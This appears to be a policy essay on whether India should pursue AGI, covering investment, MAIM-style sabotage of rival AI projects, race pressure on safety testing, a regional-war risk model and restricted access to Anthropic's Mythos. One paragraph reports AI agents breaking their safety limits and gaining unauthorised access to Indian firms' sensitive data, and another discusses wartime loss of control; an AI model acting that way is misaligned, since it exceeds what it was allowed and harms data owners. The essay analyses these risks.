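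Indian companies have much less money for this than American ones. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) reports the totals. The American figure presumably covers several years, since Business Standard's *India needs focused investment and public infrastructure to lead in AI* puts private AI investment there at $285.9 billion in 2025. The Indian government is putting $21 million into Soket AI, the developer of EKA-1, according to Mint's *Centre leads Soket AI’s $27 million seed round amid sovereign AI push*. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, raised $1 billion within months of its founding, when it had ten employees.

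In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, the physicist and columnist Sahdev (2026) thinks India should worry less about chips, because the cost of reaching any given level of AI falls every year without Indian subsidies. He would spend more on data in Indian languages, which few foreign companies will collect. This is a good argument for a country that wants useful AI but a weaker one for a country that wants to lead, because the most advanced training runs have become more expensive even as older capabilities have become cheap.

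A better method might one day produce AGI with far less computing power, and an Indian team might find it. But unless India kept the method secret, competitors with more chips could use it too.

### Would the first AGI bring a lasting advantage?

The military case for AGI starts with research. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, compares two ways to look for a new code-breaking method. Half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, might produce one promising idea a year for roughly a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. Even if each idea had only a tiny chance of working, the agents could be the better investment. Military advantage would then depend less on rare experts and more on computing power.

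But the calculation works only when ideas are easy to check. A computer can quickly confirm that it has broken a code. Generous and colleagues also mention detecting undersea vehicles, which would threaten India's nuclear-armed submarines if China managed it. A navy would have to test such a detector at sea, build hundreds of them and train crews. An AGI might shorten the design work without speeding up construction much. As with Pakistan's missile launchers, finding most of the submarines would not be enough. Generous and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They also have an interest in the subject, since they recommend a large research effort at national laboratories like their own.

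The advantage would last only if rivals stayed behind, and they might catch up in months by copying or rediscovering the method. The leader could stay ahead if its AI sped up its own further development, and disagreement about decisive advantage is mainly about whether this would happen. If each improvement makes the next one faster, a six-month lead could become permanent. But if progress soon runs into limits on chips, electricity or experiments, the lead may be worth little by the time an army can use it.

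A short lead could be dangerous too, because the country ahead might be tempted to use it before it disappeared. If Pakistan believed that India was about to gain such a lead, it might disperse its launchers, build more warheads and ask China for help. Pakistan would have to decide before anyone knew whether India's system worked, so an exaggerated announcement in New Delhi could do some of the same damage as a real breakthrough.

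### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) predicts that states will stop each other from gaining a decisive lead in superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state close to building it might succeed and dominate its rivals, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. The paper argues that rivals would therefore sabotage the project before either could happen, and that each state, knowing this, would avoid a reckless attempt. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

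The sabotage could escalate in stages. A rival might first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training, then openly attack its power supply or computers with malware, and finally bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states build large data centres away from cities and make clear how they would respond, so that an attack on a data centre would be less likely to start a wider war.

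Critics doubt that this would work as well as nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) argues that states may miss a rival's breakthrough, or may attack because they wrongly believe there has been one. *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, 2025) questions whether states would know when a project had gone too far or could be confident that sabotage would stop it. In defence of the idea, nuclear deterrence has also survived vague red lines, including Pakistan's. But there is no agreed test for when a language model is about to become a superintelligence, whereas a nuclear explosion is easy to recognise.

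The theory concerns great powers. For it to work between India and Pakistan, each country would need to be able to see the other's project and do it lasting damage, and to expect a limited response.

| Condition | Pakistan acting against India | India acting against Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the project | Tenders and large sites are public, but the purpose of a training run is not | There are few large sites, but a project could rent computers abroad |
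| Reaching it | Hard without long-range missiles or a cyberattack, since sites are spread across India | Easy, since Indian missiles struck close to Islamabad in 2025 |
| Stopping it for long | Doubtful, since India could move the work to another site | More likely, since Pakistan has few chips and little money to replace them |
| Keeping the response limited | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The last condition is the weakest. Sky47's data centre is near Islamabad, in the same area as the Nur Khan air base and the offices that handle Pakistan's nuclear planning. If Indian missiles flew towards it, Pakistani officers could easily mistake the attack for the start of a strike on nuclear command. A Pakistani attack on Google's planned site at Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, would hit American property. It would also require a weapon with a much longer range than the Fatah missiles Pakistan fired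 in 2025, and India might suspect that such a weapon carried a nuclear warhead.

Cyber sabotage is more plausible because it kills nobody directly and the attacker can deny it. But a secret attack is a poor deterrent, since the victim may blame a software fault and restart training. If the victim finds the intruder, it has to work out whether military networks were also a target.

MAIM therefore seems a poor guide to relations between India and Pakistan, but it fits India's position relative to the great powers somewhat better. If an Indian project approached AGI, China would have more reason than Pakistan to fear it and more means to disrupt it. The United States could slow the project without sabotage by refusing to sell India more chips.

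India and Pakistan could instead agree not to attack each other's data centres, by extending their 1988 agreement on nuclear installations. This would contradict MAIM, which relies on data centres being vulnerable. But the two countries would give up very little, because neither has an AGI project worth sabotaging, and the agreement would protect buildings that banks, hospitals and government offices increasingly depend on. The main difficulty would be data centres also used for military work, which each side would want to remain free to attack.

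### Safety under pressure

A race could also lead developers to neglect safety. Suppose one country believes it is three months ahead of its rival, but thorough testing of its new system would take six months. It expects to lose its lead if it finishes the tests, so it might skip half of them to stay level, and risk releasing a system that nobody properly understands. This could happen even if the country is wrong about how close its rival is.

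A national AGI programme might be run more carefully than a commercial one. A government that loses control of its own AI may become the first victim, and armies dislike weapons that behave unpredictably. A single state programme could also face less commercial pressure than competing companies do. But it would probably be secret, which would keep out independent testers who might find faults. India and Pakistan would also know less about each other's programmes than American companies know about their competitors.

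India is exposed to this danger even without its own programme. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* reports that AI agents belonging to Anthropic and OpenAI broke their safety limits and gained unauthorised access to Indian firms' sensitive data. CERT-In, the government agency that handles cyber incidents, had disclosed the intrusions. They were far less serious than the loss of control people fear from AGI, but they show that a failure in an American laboratory can harm organisations in India.

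### How a regional war could raise global risks

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* whether smaller wars deserve more attention from people who study catastrophic risks from AI. Such wars could draw in great powers, help terrorists or make losing control of advanced AI more likely. The paper does not estimate the risk of great-power war itself, so it does not compare the two kinds of war numerically.

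Its first model follows one conflict at a time and multiplies four terms:

risk = rate of smaller wars × rate of great-power involvement × escalation rate × (1 − de-escalation rate)

Its second model covers indirect effects. It multiplies the usual rate of crises between great powers by the share that become wars, and then by a factor for the destabilising effect of smaller wars, where 1 means no effect. Smaller wars might raise this factor by damaging trust, spreading disinformation or giving armies a place to test AI weapons.

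Kempkey and colleagues put no numbers into either model, so the ones here are invented to illustrate which terms matter. If great powers back opposite sides in half of smaller wars, a fifth of those wars come close to a great-power clash, and diplomats prevent 95 per cent of those clashes, the risk of a clash per war is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 in 200. If great powers back opposite sides in 55 per cent of wars, the risk rises by only a tenth. If diplomats prevent 90 per cent of clashes instead of 95, the risk doubles. On this model, AI that disrupts crisis communication could be more dangerous than AI that makes it cheaper to support an ally.

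Kempkey and colleagues label the formula's first result as the probability of great-power war given a smaller war, but once they include the rate of smaller wars, it becomes the expected number of great-power wars over a period. They also acknowledge that involvement and escalation may not be independent, because great powers often work through proxies to keep a conflict limited.

None of the dozens of proxy conflicts in the Cold War led to direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to successful management of a high risk, and warn that AI could weaken that management by speeding up decisions. The risk might instead have been low to begin with. Even if there were 40 such conflicts, a record of no superpower wars would be compatible with a risk of up to about 7 per cent in each, so it doesn't establish whether the risk was high or low.

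The paper gives India and Pakistan as one of its main current examples, and describes the United States and its partners as India's patrons and China as Pakistan's. During the war of 1971, the United States and China supported Pakistan, the Soviet Union supported India, and Washington sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal. The paper is therefore not quite right to say that the two countries did not have opposing great-power patrons during the Cold War. The present arrangement is also less symmetrical than the word "patrons" implies. China arms Pakistan, but the United States has no treaty obligation to defend India and pressed both governments to stop fighting in May 2025.

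The claim about loss of control is the most tentative. Kempkey and colleagues describe three ways in which a smaller war could contribute:

- Armies might deploy a poorly controlled system early because they need it.
- An overstretched government might let AI replace people in intelligence or command.
- The confusion of war might make it harder to notice and stop a failing system.

All of this applies only if the countries at war can obtain very capable AI, and the paper treats it as too speculative for even a rough calculation. The paper adds that war could have the opposite effect, since commanders want reliable weapons. Its probabilities for the other two risks express confidence that a risk would rise, not how much it would rise. The paper gives good reasons to study crises between India and Pakistan more closely, but it does not show that such a crisis is likely to cause an AI catastrophe.

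### Access to other countries' most capable models

If anyone builds AGI, it is much more likely to be American or Chinese companies than India or Pakistan. India and Pakistan would then depend on what those companies and their governments let them use. India has already experienced some of this with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding flaws in software.

Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026 because attackers could use the same skill. It gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their systems first. India's finance minister held a meeting that month about the danger to banks. In June, Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that a small number of unnamed Indian organisations had received access. The government was still negotiating its own access in July. By November,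 CERT-In also had access.

Washington also showed that it could cut off access. According to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using a newer model, Fable 5. The Indian government responded by planning computing infrastructure under domestic control. Mint's *India’s $25 billion deep tech bet* reports that Anthropic also disabled another model, Mythos 5, for foreign nationals. CERT-In's later access, which India had to request, suggests that the United States makes exceptions for partners.

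How much India lost by waiting depends on how good the alternatives were. Official estimates are hard to compare:

| Date | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2026 | Existing models can carry out 60–70% of the testing | Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) |
| 13 July 2026 | Substitute models have 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities | *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) |
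| November 2026 | Other models have 80–85% of its capabilities | Aaj Tak's *CERT-In को मिला पावरफुल AI Mythos, सरकारी पोर्टल को मिलेगी फुल सिक्योरिटी* |

The first two claims use the same figure but mean different things. A cheaper model might complete 70 per cent of the tests and still miss the most dangerous flaws, if the tests that would find them are in the other 30 per cent. The third claim might reflect better models or just a different estimate. None of the claims refers to a test that an outsider could repeat.

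An official told The Indian Express that CERT-In was giving Mythos only small datasets because the model runs on servers that India doesn't control. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* reports that the agency works in an isolated environment and may gradually expand the tests. The caution is reasonable, because the agency would have to show the model a power grid's software to find its weaknesses, and anyone who could read the results would have a list of ways to attack the grid. The Indian Express also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. That doesn't mean Anthropic would share Indian data, but a security agency has to consider the possibility.

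There is no public report that Pakistan has received Mythos. It may get comparable help from China, and an arrangement between their armed forces would probably stay secret. If India and Pakistan relied on different great powers for their best AI, each supplier could threaten to withdraw access. In a crisis, that threat might help bring about a ceasefire, but it might also encourage a government to act early, while it still had access.

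### How long open weights take to catch up

Open-weight models reduce this dependence, but Epoch estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the most capable models by about three months on average. Open weights also narrow the gap between India and Pakistan, because both countries can download a new model on the day it is released, though India keeps an advantage in chips, engineers and data.

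The delay matters especially in cyber defence. Suppose a restricted model can find a certain kind of flaw today, and an open-weight model will be able to find it three months from now. A defender with early access has three months to repair its systems before attackers everywhere can look for the same flaw. A defender that gets access after four months has no head start. About seven months passed between the launch of Project Glasswing and the reports that CERT-In had Mythos. The agency may still have been ahead of attackers, since a three-month average is a poor guide to one unusually strong model, but it had lost much of the time that early access was meant to provide.

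AGI might not follow the same pattern. Developers publish weights partly to win customers, but a government that believed a model offered a decisive military advantage would probably forbid them to publish its weights. The delay could then grow from months to years when it mattered most.

### Should India try to reach the frontier?

Supporters of a frontier programme can point to Fable 5, which Indian users lost because of a decision in Washington. Mint reports that Anandamoy Roychowdhury, an investor, told CNBC that American restrictions help India by making it develop its own technology before someone cuts it off. He has put 80 per cent of his Asia-Pacific fund into India, so he stands to gain if the government agrees. Supporters can also argue that skills take years to build. If progress towards AGI suddenly accelerated, a country with no team near the frontier might not be able to understand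 what was happening or respond to it.

India is making more money available through a research fund, which is to provide ₹1 lakh crore (a trillion rupees, or about $11 billion) over six years, and private investors should add more. But Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the government cut its estimate for the fund's first year from ₹20,000 crore to ₹3,000 crore. The fund also covers many technologies, from drones to spacecraft, so only part of the money would go to AI.

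Opponents of a national AGI programme say that India can protect itself without leading in AI. Srinivasan (2026), in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, argues that India does not have to win the race to build the best models, and should aim to be a country that nobody can switch off. Hindustan Times' *Lessons for India from the Nvidia saga, and the AI race* recommends that India own only the strategically important capabilities, use partners for the rest, and spend its limited money on small, efficient models and secure infrastructure.

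The case against an Indian AGI programme is stronger for now, mainly because India would have to train a frontier model on processors from American companies. It would therefore still depend on the US government, which ordered the Fable 5 cut-off. Washington might be least willing to allow chip sales if the project looked likely to succeed. A publicly declared attempt at AGI could also alarm China and Pakistan years before it produced anything India could use, whereas a better translation model would not alarm them.

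India still has reason to continue advanced training. Its few capable teams are worth funding for their experience, and they could also judge how close others are to AGI. They could do this while a year or two behind the leaders, at a small fraction of the cost of catching up. India would also need dedicated staff to test foreign models as soon as they appear, and enough government-controlled chips to run those models in an emergency. The decision not to try to catch up would be worth revisiting if India began making competitive AI chips, if developers stopped publishing strong open-weight models, or if Washington cut India off for longer.
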